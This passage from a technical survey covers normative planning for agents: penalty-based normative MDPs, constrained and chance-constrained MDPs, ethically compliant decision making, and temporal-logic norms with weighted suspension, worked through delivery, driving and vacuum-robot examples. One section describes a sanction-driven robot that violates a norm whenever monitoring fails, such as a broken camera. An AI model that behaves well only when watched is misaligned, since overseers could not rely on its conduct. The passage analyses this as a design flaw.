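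Agents that had learned with too low a probability earned less than they expected and discovered from the unexpected fines that their estimates were wrong, while those that had learned with too high a probability earned what they expected and had no reason to change. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an authority could save money by watching newcomers closely at first, then watching them less once their estimates have settled.

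They also claim that the agents with high estimates could have earned more by parking illegally. This does not follow from their payoffs, because at a detection probability of 0.5 parking illegally loses 0.25 on average. It has a positive expected payoff only if the probability is below one third, so the authority's trick makes a difference only if its true detection rate is that low. The paper is a two-page abstract with one small simulation, and it does not test the trick.

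### Obeying the sanction instead of the norm

An agent that plans in this way can look obedient while giving the norm itself no weight. Suppose the manager relies on a camera to find out whether the robot has disturbed a sleeper, and the camera breaks. The detection probability is now zero, so the robot's best policy is the same as if the norm did not exist, even though the sleeper still wakes up. The authority could also get the robot to comply by making it believe in a nonexistent camera. In both cases, the robot's behaviour depends on its expected fine and not on what the norm protects.

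Unobserved actions are a problem for human cooperation too. Odouard (2021) models a population in which half of all actions go unseen and therefore unpunished, and asks whether people might still cooperate because they have internalised the majority's norms. An NMDP agent has no equivalent of internalised norms unless its designer adds one.

Defenders of penalties can reply that institutions do work through sanctions. In a collective-action problem, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each person does better by not cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes accounts on which norms backed by sanctions solve such problems, even among people who care only about themselves. Cheang and colleagues report a similar result from simulations of learning agents in such games, with harsher punishments tending to produce better outcomes. Sanctions also allow sensible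 violations. *Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes agents that break an obligation and accept the sanction if complying would prevent them from achieving an important goal.

The reply is convincing when the NMDP is used to predict how self-interested agents will respond to a set of rules, or to help an authority decide how much to spend on monitoring. It is less convincing as a reason to build a delivery robot this way, because the robot's owner presumably wants it to let people sleep even when nobody is watching. The owner can do this with the same mathematics by setting $D(n)$ to 1 in the robot's model and choosing a penalty that reflects the harm of waking someone. The robot's behavior then no longer depends on whether anyone would catch it, but it will still violate a norm if the reward is high enough.

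### Constrained MDPs

A constraint removes this last possibility. In a constrained MDP, each state and action has a violation cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

When there are several norms, each can have its own cost and budget. Value iteration does not solve this problem directly, because it chooses the action for each state separately. Under a budget, how much risk the agent can take in one state depends on how much it takes in the others.

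The standard method instead looks for the policy's occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both the total reward and the total cost are weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a}\mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
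& \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The middle line is a bookkeeping condition: the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states, with discounting. Once the software has found the best $\mu$, the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\mu(s,b)}.$$

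An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes. This follows from a general fact about linear programs. If a program has a best solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirements that variables be non-negative. Without a budget, there is one constraint per state, which leaves one positive $\mu(s,a)$, and so one action, for each state the agent visits. A budget adds one constraint and allows one more positive variable, so the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. It does so when one action would exceed the budget and the other would leave part of it unused.

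The starting probabilities also matter more than in an ordinary MDP, where the same policy is optimal from every state. The budget limits an average over all starting states, so starting in a risky state more or less often can change what the agent should do in every state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes the solution as a function of the starting probabilities.

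### Chance constraints

With a chance constraint in place of the cost budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{Viol})\le\delta.$$

Wachi and colleagues call constraints of this kind hard to solve directly, but there is an exact method if the model is known, the number of states is small and the task lasts a fixed number of steps. The designer adds to each state a flag that is 0 until the first violation and 1 from then on. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines the occupancy measure for tasks of fixed length as $q_h(s,a)$, the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$ at step $h$. If $v(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes a violation, then

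$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{Viol}) = \sum_h\sum_{s,a} q_h\big((s,0),a\big)\,v(s,a).$$

The sum counts only violations that happen while the flag is still 0, so it counts each run at most once. The sum is linear in $q$, so the problem is again a linear program.

The flag also shows a weakness of chance constraints. After the first violation, further violations do not change $\Pr_\pi(\text{Viol})$, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid them. A robot that has already woken one person may enter every other bedroom on the corridor if that saves time. A limit on the expected number of violations is stricter and avoids this problem.

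### Ethically compliant systems

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply constraints to ethical theories. They object to writing ethical requirements into the reward function, because small changes to it can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour and because it forces designers to convert ethical and practical concerns into one unit. In their framework, the MDP describes only the task. A separate moral principle $\rho$ takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral", and the system solves

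$$\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi).$$

Testing whole policies lets the system avoid conflicts several steps ahead. The "ethical governor" used in some earlier robots checks only the current step, as does van Riemsdijk and colleagues' execution mechanism, so both can miss a later conflict.

Svegliato and colleagues give three examples of a moral principle, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory:

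- Divine command theory uses a set of forbidden states. A policy passes if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one.
- Prima facie duties, named after W. D. Ross's theory of duties that can conflict, uses a penalty for neglecting each duty. A policy passes if its expected total penalty is at most a tolerance $\tau$.
- Virtue ethics uses a set of recorded runs by a moral exemplar. A policy passes if, in every state, it does something an exemplar did in that state.

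All three constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so the system can add them to the linear program above. Divine command theory is equivalent to sure compliance, and prima facie duties are equivalent to a cost budget. Chance makes the virtue-ethics test hard to pass. No action is acceptable in a state that no exemplar visited, so the robot must avoid every action that might lead to such a state, for example through a wheel slip.

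To measure how much the task suffers, Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest loss of value in any state:

$$\psi = \max_s\big|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\big|,$$

where $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy that passes the test and $\pi^*$ is the best policy overall. An earlier demonstration, in Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein's *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), had a simulated robot crossing a library with duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. It took a longer route, and the price was 12.7, or 15.2%.

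The 2021 simulations used a self-driving car on three journeys through a small city. The car observed light pedestrian traffic on a road with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic otherwise. It could then drive at the speed limit or at 10 mph below or above it. Its only reward was for saving time. The price of morality, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy, was as follows:

| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
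|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also below the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
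| Virtue ethics | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious exemplars drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. These are also the fastest speeds that the stricter divine-command setting allows, and the two settings' rows are identical. Here, the ethical theory affected the results only through the driving behaviour it allowed. With a tolerance of 9, the car drove above the limit with a fixed probability on the first road in light traffic. A budget can produce this kind of randomisation.

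The user study compared the constraint method, which used prima facie duties, with changing the reward function. Seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the same car both ways, in random order. The car was allowed to drive above the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation. It was never allowed to drive above the limit in heavy traffic. With the constraint method, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements. With changes to the reward function, most of the policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The constraint method also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45.

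The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the constraint method. "At most once in expectation" is already a limit, so an expert could enter it almost directly as a tolerance, whereas anyone changing the reward function had to find penalties that produced it. The study shows that constraints are easier to use when the requirements already take the form of limits. It does not test designers who start with a vaguer idea, such as that waking people is bad.

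### When no policy passes

A constraint can be so strict that no policy satisfies it. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider the model or the ethical requirements. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, see this as an advantage because it gives developers a chance to ask whether a machine should do the job at all. In one of their examples, a car merges into a single lane under a version of the Golden Rule that sets a tolerance for how much the car's actions may reduce the expected value for any other driver. When they added a risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the rule at tolerances below 0.5, and the program stopped without returning one.

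They also found that the price of morality does not always fall when the tolerance rises, even if the policy changes. Because the price is the largest loss in any state, it does not reflect improvements in other states. A developer who looks only at the price could therefore conclude that relaxing a constraint had no effect.

Stopping is reasonable while a developer is still designing the system, but it is less useful when a robot is already in a corridor and every option breaks a norm. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by having the agent choose the policies that cause the least harm and then, among those, the ones that do the most good. Some policy always causes the least harm, so the agent always has a policy to follow.

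### The delivery robot under both methods

The delivery robot cannot see into the room, but it can treat its belief as the state, and with at most two readings there are only a few possible beliefs. Suppose first that it pays a penalty $w$ for entering while someone is asleep. If it takes one reading and enters only after "empty", it pays 1 for the reading, earns 10 with probability 0.59 and earns 6 otherwise:

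$$-1 + 0.59\times 10 + 0.41\times 6 = 7.36.$$

It violates the norm with probability $0.3\times 0.1 = 0.03$. A robot that wants two "empty" readings can go straight to the detour if the first says "occupied", so it pays for the second reading only with probability 0.59. Both readings say "empty" with probability 0.451, and the expected reward is

$$-1 - 0.59 + 0.451\times 10 + 0.549\times 6 = 6.214.$$

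The penalty lowers each of these rewards by $w$ times the probability of a violation. The robot should switch between neighbouring policies at the value of $w$ that makes their reduced rewards equal. For example, $10 - 0.3w = 7.36 - 0.03w$ when $w \approx 9.8$.

| Policy | Expected reward | Violation probability | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without reading | 10 | 0.3 | below 9.8 |
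| Read once, enter if "empty" | 7.36 | 0.03 | 9.8 to 42.4 |
| Read up to twice, enter if both say "empty" | 6.214 | 0.003 | 42.4 to 71.3 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | above 71.3 |

No other policy, such as entering after an "occupied" reading, is ever best. If the penalty is a fine that the robot pays only when caught, $w$ is the fine times the probability of being caught.

Now suppose that the owner sets no penalty but requires the probability of a violation to be at most 0.02. The robot can violate the norm only once per run, so this chance constraint is also a limit on the expected number of violations. One reading is too risky, at 0.03, and two readings are safer than necessary, at 0.003. The best policy mixes them. If the robot uses one reading with probability $q$ and two otherwise, it reaches the bound exactly when

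$$0.03\,q + 0.003\,(1-q) = 0.02,$$

which gives $q\approx 0.63$. The expected reward is $0.63\times 7.36 + 0.37\times 6.214 \approx 6.94$. The two policies differ only after a first "empty", so the robot randomises only there: it enters with probability 0.63 and otherwise reads again. If the owner did not allow it to randomise, its best option would be to read up to twice, for 6.214.

### The penalty hidden in a constraint

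Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, and the dual of the constrained MDP connects the two methods. In terms of costs, the dual that *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives is

$$\min_{V,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s p_0(s)V(s)+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge R(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s')$$

for every state and action. For a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest $V$ that meets these conditions is the solution of an ordinary Bellman equation in which each unit of violation cost reduces the reward by $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the achievable reward rises as the budget grows. If some policy satisfies the constraint, the dual and the original program have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality that *Last-Iterate Convergent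 Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses to find optimal policies.

For the delivery robot, one can find the multiplier by relaxing the bound slightly. Moving all the probability from two readings to one raises the violation probability by 0.027 and the reward by 1.146. A slightly looser bound therefore adds reward at the rate

$$\lambda = \frac{7.36-6.214}{0.03-0.003} = \frac{1.146}{0.027}\approx 42.4.$$

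This is also the penalty at which the robot switches from one reading to two. With $w = 42.4$, both policies are worth about 6.09 after the penalty, and so is any mixture of them. Adding $\lambda$ times the bound gives $6.09 + 42.4\times 0.02\approx 6.94$, which is the reward of the best mixture, as strong duality implies.

The owner still could not have got the same behaviour by setting the penalty to 42.4, because at that value the robot has no reason to prefer the mixture with 0.63 to any other. With a penalty of 42, it reads once and exceeds the bound. With a penalty of 43, it is willing to read twice and gives up reward for safety that the owner did not ask for. Knowing the penalty is also not enough to work out the bound, because the multiplier is 42.4 for every bound between 0.003 and 0.03.

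Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, found similar problems with penalties in training neural networks. In one example, they needed seven training runs to find a penalty that would remove half of a network's parameters. They also give a case where no penalty works. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is where $\sin x=\epsilon$. But for any penalty $c$, the function $\cos x + c\sin x$ is smallest at one of the two ends, where $\sin x$ is 0 or 1.

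A constrained MDP avoids this kind of failure if the agent may randomise, because mixing policies gives results between those of the individual policies. If the owner requires a deterministic policy, the best policy that meets the bound may not be optimal under any penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues' other main objection to penalties is that they make owners harder to hold accountable. If an owner states a bound of 0.02, others can check it, and raising it to 0.03 obviously relaxes it. Lowering a penalty from 43 to 42 affects the sleeper more but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that people are willing to trade against other goals.

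The multiplier is useful even to an owner who prefers constraints, because it shows the penalty that the bound implies. With a bound of 0.02, the robot acts as if waking someone carried a penalty of 42.4 units, while using the room instead of the detour gains 4. An owner who thinks 42.4 is too low can tighten the bound. Below 0.003, the robot has to mix two readings with the detour, and the multiplier rises to 71.3.

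## Norms about sequences of events, and norms that conflict

A constrained MDP assigns violation costs to single states and actions. This suits a norm such as "do not enter while someone is asleep", but not "reply before the deadline". Suppose the building manager sends the delivery robot messages, and the robot must answer each within two steps. If the robot is in the corridor with an unanswered message, its position and inbox look the same whether the message came a moment ago or an hour ago, so the robot cannot tell from the state whether a reply now would be on time.

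The remedy is to add the missing history to the state, like the flag that marks the first violation in a chance constraint. A designer could work out by hand what to record for each norm, but this is slow and easy to get wrong. With temporal logic, the designer writes the norm as a formula, and a program works out what the state has to record.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, describes whole runs. Its formulas start from facts that are true or false in a state, such as "the robot is in the room", and combine them with "not", "and", "or" and four temporal operators. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define them as follows:

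- $X\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $F\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds at some step from now on.
- $G\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds eventually, and $\varphi$ holds until then.

(This $F$ is unrelated to the $F$ of "forbidden".) A number on an operator sets a time limit, so $F^{\le 2}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds within two steps. The delivery robot's prohibition is $G\,\neg(\text{inside}\wedge\text{asleep})$, and its duty to answer messages is

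$$G(\text{message}\rightarrow F^{\le 2}\,\text{reply}),$$

where "message" is true only on the step when a message arrives.

Without the time limit, the formula is $G(\text{message}\rightarrow F\,\text{reply})$, and a robot that has ignored a message for a year has not yet violated it, because the robot could still reply. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety specifications from liveness specifications. If a run breaks a safety specification, some finite beginning of the run already rules out compliance. With a liveness specification, the agent can still comply after any finite beginning. Prohibitions and deadlines are safety specifications. A duty to reply eventually is a liveness specification, so nobody could prove from a finite log that the robot had broken it.

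### The automaton and the product MDP

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the run. For the two-step deadline, four states are enough if no message arrives while another is waiting. The automaton starts in "nothing pending" and moves to "two steps left" when a message arrives. From there it moves as follows:

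| Present state | If the robot replies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps left | Nothing pending | One step left |
| One step left | Nothing pending | Missed |
| Missed | Missed | Missed |

A run complies if the automaton never enters "missed". Other formulas need a more general test, because compliance with a liveness specification depends on the entire infinite run. A common choice is the deterministic Rabin automaton, which has pairs of state sets, $(\text{Fin},\text{Inf})$. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. The deadline needs only one pair, with "missed" in Fin and "nothing pending" in Inf.

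The product MDP runs the automaton alongside the original MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. If $L(s')$ is the set of facts true in $s'$, and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule, then

$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The automaton adds no randomness and only records what has happened, so the planner can treat the product of the MDP and the automaton as an ordinary MDP. In the corridor with two steps left, the robot may drive past the door before replying, but with one step left it replies at once. This policy needs memory in the original MDP, which the robot supplies by updating the automaton as it acts.

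Ding, Smith and colleagues work through a larger case in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011). A robot repeatedly collects surveillance tasks at one place in a building. With probability 0.4 the task is to observe an event in region 9, and otherwise one in region 7. The event in region 7 is always visible, but a visit to region 9 reveals the event there only with probability 0.8, so the robot may have to go back several times. It must complete each task before collecting the next, and it must keep collecting tasks forever. The MDP has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so their product has 780.

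### Why it is enough to reach an accepting component

The planner now searches for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Ding and colleagues use a result from probabilistic model checking to avoid testing infinite runs one by one, which would be impossible.

An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in them, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state in Fin and at least one in Inf. Once inside an accepting end component, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by continuing to use all the component's actions, which takes it through every state there infinitely often and never into Fin.

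The agent also has probability zero of satisfying the formula in any other way. In a finite MDP, every run eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. If the actions the agent keeps taking there could lead out of the set, the agent would almost surely leave. The states and actions that recur forever therefore form an end component, and the run satisfies the formula only if that component is accepting.

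The maximum probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. This is a much easier problem. Let $x(p)$ be the best probability of getting there from product state $p$. It is 1 inside the accepting components and 0 wherever no policy can reach one. Elsewhere it satisfies

$$x(p)=\max_a\sum_{p'}T^{\times}(p,a,p')\,x(p'),$$

which is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. Ding and colleagues solve it as a linear program.

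### When every policy scores zero

The method fails if the norms cannot all be met. The product MDP then has no accepting component that the agent can reach, so every policy satisfies the combined formula with probability zero, and all policies are equally optimal. A robot that briefly breaks one minor norm scores the same as one that breaks all of them continually.

Deontic logic has a similar problem with conflicts. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as two obligations that hold at the same time although the agent cannot fulfil both. In standard systems, one such conflict implies that everything is obligatory, a result known as normative explosion. The logic then gives no more guidance than a planner for which every policy is optimal.

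The probability of satisfying the formula can be zero even when the norms do not contradict each other. If messages keep arriving forever and every attempt to reply has some fixed chance of failing, the delivery robot will almost surely miss a deadline, whatever it does. Even where the probability starts above zero, breaking a prohibition reduces it to zero permanently, so the robot has no more reason to obey afterwards than it has under a chance constraint. Joining norms into a single formula therefore cannot capture contrary-to-duty obligations, because once the robot wakes someone, the formula is false whether or not the robot reports it.

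One solution is to measure how badly a run breaks the formula. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) relaxes the product MDP so that the agent may violate the formula, and assigns a penalty to each transition that violates it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) applies the same idea to agents that learn. Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier method also penalizes violations, but it gives each norm its own automaton and weight, so the agent can set one norm aside while obeying the others.

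### Suspending norms at a price

In their method, a norm is a pair $\langle w,\varphi\rangle$ of an LTL formula $\varphi$ and a positive weight $w$. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and, for every norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the new state and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the agent incurs the cost $w$. The violation cost of a run is the discounted total

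$$\text{Viol}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,W_t,$$

where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step $t$. Earlier planners had used a similar device, weighted skipping, but only for finite runs in environments without chance.

Before the agent acts, it computes its policy in four stages:

1. It translates each norm into an automaton and builds the product of the MDP with all of them. Actions in this product include the choices to keep or suspend.
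2. It finds the accepting end components. Suspension lets the agent hold an automaton in place, so it can often reach such a component even when the norms conflict.
3. Within each component, it uses value iteration, with the weights as costs, to find the lowest expected violation cost of staying there forever.
4. It runs value iteration again over the whole product to find the cheapest way into the components. States from which no component is reachable keep the highest possible cost, $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent avoids them.

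The third stage can fail because the behaviour with the lowest violation cost inside a component may never visit a state that the formula requires the agent to visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz's first fix is to have the agent take a random action from the component with a small probability $\epsilon$, which guarantees that it visits every state but occasionally raises the violation cost. Their second fix is to keep only the actions with the lowest violation cost and look for end components among those, which solved the problem in every domain they tried.

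Chance also causes difficulty during execution, because the agent chooses to keep or suspend a norm before it knows how its action will turn out. Suppose it keeps a norm against getting damaged, and an unlucky outcome damages the agent anyway. The norm's automaton would then be in a state like "missed", which it could not leave, so further damage would make no difference to the norm.

To prevent this, the agent reinterprets its history at every step. It goes back over its earlier decisions to keep or suspend and asks which set of decisions, given what actually happened, would leave it in the best position. For each product state $\hat s$ that is consistent with the history, it records $C_t(\hat s)$, the lowest cost of the decisions that lead there. It then takes its present state to be the one that minimises

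$$C_t(\hat s)+\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{Viol}^*(\hat s),$$

where $\text{Viol}^*$ is the lowest expected cost from that state on. The damaged robot treats the unlucky step as one on which it had suspended the norm, counts the cost once, and continues to protect itself. It updates the costs $C_t$ from one step to the next, so it does not have to replay the whole history.

Separate automata also allow for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another norm is violated. If the delivery robot wakes someone, it can suspend the prohibition on waking people for that step, while the automaton for its duty to report still reads the violation and starts counting.

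Norms with deadlines work less well. A robot that has missed a deadline can retroactively treat the duty to reply as suspended on the step when the message arrived. The automaton then stays in "nothing pending", and the robot is penalized for only one suspension. A very late reply brings about the same penalty as no reply, so the robot has no reason to reply late. A designer who wants late replies has to add a second norm that requires them.

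### The vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on a simulated robot that cleans two rooms. Each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery, and the robot has to dock to recharge. A human moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99. There are four norms, shown here with slightly simplified formulas:

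| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N1: Keep all rooms clean | $G\,\text{roomsClean}$ | 1 |
| N2: Do not get damaged | $G\,\neg\text{robotDamaged}$ | 200 |
| N3: Do not injure humans or let them be injured | $G\,\neg\text{injured}$ | 40,000 |
| N4: Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | $G(\neg\text{talk}\;U\;\neg\text{talking})$ | 5 |

In the first scenario the robot has only N1, which it cannot fully satisfy because the human keeps making messes and its battery runs down. A planner that maximised the probability of satisfying N1 would be indifferent between cleaning and doing nothing. With suspension, the robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks. It leaves dirt for a few steps because an empty battery would permanently stop it from cleaning.

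In the second scenario there is a puddle in the robot's room, and N2 also applies. Vacuuming the puddle would damage the robot, but the water evaporates in three steps. Waiting means suspending N1 for those steps, for a total penalty of $1+0.99+0.99^2\approx 2.97$, whereas the penalty for vacuuming would be 200. The robot waits, and if the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it goes and cleans that up.

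The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which does not disappear and injures the human on every visit to the room. N3 now applies as well. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least

$$1+40{,}000\times 0.125=5{,}001,$$

while vacuuming it up costs 200 for the damage to the robot. The robot vacuums. The figure of 5,001 is a lower bound because it counts the injury only if the human walks in. If the robot had to suspend N3 before knowing where the human would go, it would incur the full 40,000.

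In the fourth scenario, the robot can warn the human about the glass, after which the human can enter the room safely. But the human is on the phone, so a warning may violate N4. The robot needs one step to reach the human, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is, it suspends N1 forever, and the total cost is

$$5\times 0.99\times 0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.99}=3.96+100=103.96.$$

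This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never removes the glass.

All four policies are plausible, but the scenarios are demonstrations, and Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights by hand. They did not compare the method with another planner or ask people whether they agreed with the robot's decisions.

### What the discount factor decides

Almost all of the 103.96 comes from the second term, the cost of living with broken glass forever, and that term depends entirely on the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test other values, but it is easy to put one into their formula. With a discount factor of 0.999, warning the human costs

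$$5\times 0.999\times 0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.999}=3.996+1{,}000\approx 1{,}004.$$

Vacuuming immediately still has a penalty of 200, so the robot should now remove the glass and accept the damage. This reverses the earlier verdict, even though the glass, the human and the weights are the same.

Either discount factor is defensible. If discounting represents the chance that the run ends at each step, 0.99 corresponds to runs of 100 steps on average and 0.999 to runs of 1,000. If somebody else will sweep up the glass after about 100 steps, warning the human and leaving the glass is sensible. However, Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced discounting to keep the total cost finite, which any factor below 1 would do, and they call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

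The effect of the weights also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, suspending N1 forever has a total discounted weight of 100, which is less than suspending N2 once. Suspending N2 forever has a total of 20,000, which is less than suspending N3 once. The weights therefore act almost like a strict ranking of these three norms, except when a serious violation is merely possible. At 0.999, suspending N1 forever has a total of 1,000 and outweighs damage to the robot. A designer who changes the discount factor but not the weights changes the priorities among the norms, probably without meaning to.

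Kasenberg and Scheutz consider two replacements for discounting. Planning over a fixed number of steps would be about as short-sighted as discounting. Averaging the cost per step over an endless run would leave temporary violations with no effect on the result. The robot would vacuum up the glass, because leaving it forever has an average cost of 1 per step and vacuuming it has an average of zero. But injuring the human once also has an average cost of zero.

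Kazemi and colleagues argue for using average reward in tasks that never end, partly because a discount factor would have to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on probabilities that a learning agent does not know. Their method first maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal specification and then the average reward. It only handles specifications that no finite beginning of a run can violate, which excludes deadlines and prohibitions. Writing $F\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", turns any formula $\varphi$ into such a specification. For N3, this would mean that from some point on the robot never injures anyone, so any finite number of earlier injuries would be acceptable.

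Raising the discount factor towards 1 leads to a similar difficulty. A policy that is optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor is also optimal for the average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses this result to learn such policies. With a factor close enough to 1, the total penalty for suspending N1 forever would exceed 40,000, so the robot would injure a human once rather than leave a room dirty forever.

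No single discount factor avoids both problems, because the method adds trivial violations that go on forever to serious ones that happen once. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a hybrid criterion as future work and mention replacing the weights with a lexicographic order, in which no amount of dirt could outweigh an injury. Other planners let the user rank temporal goals directly. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds priorities to the logic, although its planner still turns them into a score whose expected value it minimises. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) allows for goals that the user cannot compare.

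### Computation and knowledge

The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm multiplies the number of states in the product by the size of its automaton and doubles the number of actions, because the agent can either keep or suspend that norm. With four norms, there are 16 versions of every ordinary action. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the method quickly becomes intractable even for norm sets of moderate size, and suggest planning only with the norms likely to matter in a given situation. Krishnamoorthy's modular method for normative MDPs uses the same strategy.

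A single complicated norm can also require a lot of computation. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the work of checking an MDP against an LTL formula can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP. Ding and colleagues are more optimistic about practice, citing tests in which the automata for many formulas were far smaller than the worst case. They also point out that a planner can delete transitions for combinations of facts that never occur in the building. For plain prohibitions and "eventually" goals, the planner does not need a Rabin automaton, and the work grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

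Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the agent knows every transition probability, which they admit is rare in practice, and that it can see the full state. Ding and colleagues relax the second assumption slightly. Their robot does not know in advance what it will find in a region, but it always knows where it is and sees the relevant facts correctly on arrival. The delivery robot cannot see into the room, so it would not know which state the automaton for its prohibition is in. Handling temporal formulas with hidden states, or with both hidden states and uncertain probabilities, requires further methods.

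### Norms that change

The vacuum robot's norms never change, and it computes its policy only once. In ordinary life, people change their instructions and add exceptions over time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. Later, she says it must share her health conditions with her children.

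If a planner with weighted norms kept Karli's first instruction unchanged, it would wrongly penalize telling the husband about her prescriptions. This would be like fining the seaside cottage's owner for a permitted fence.

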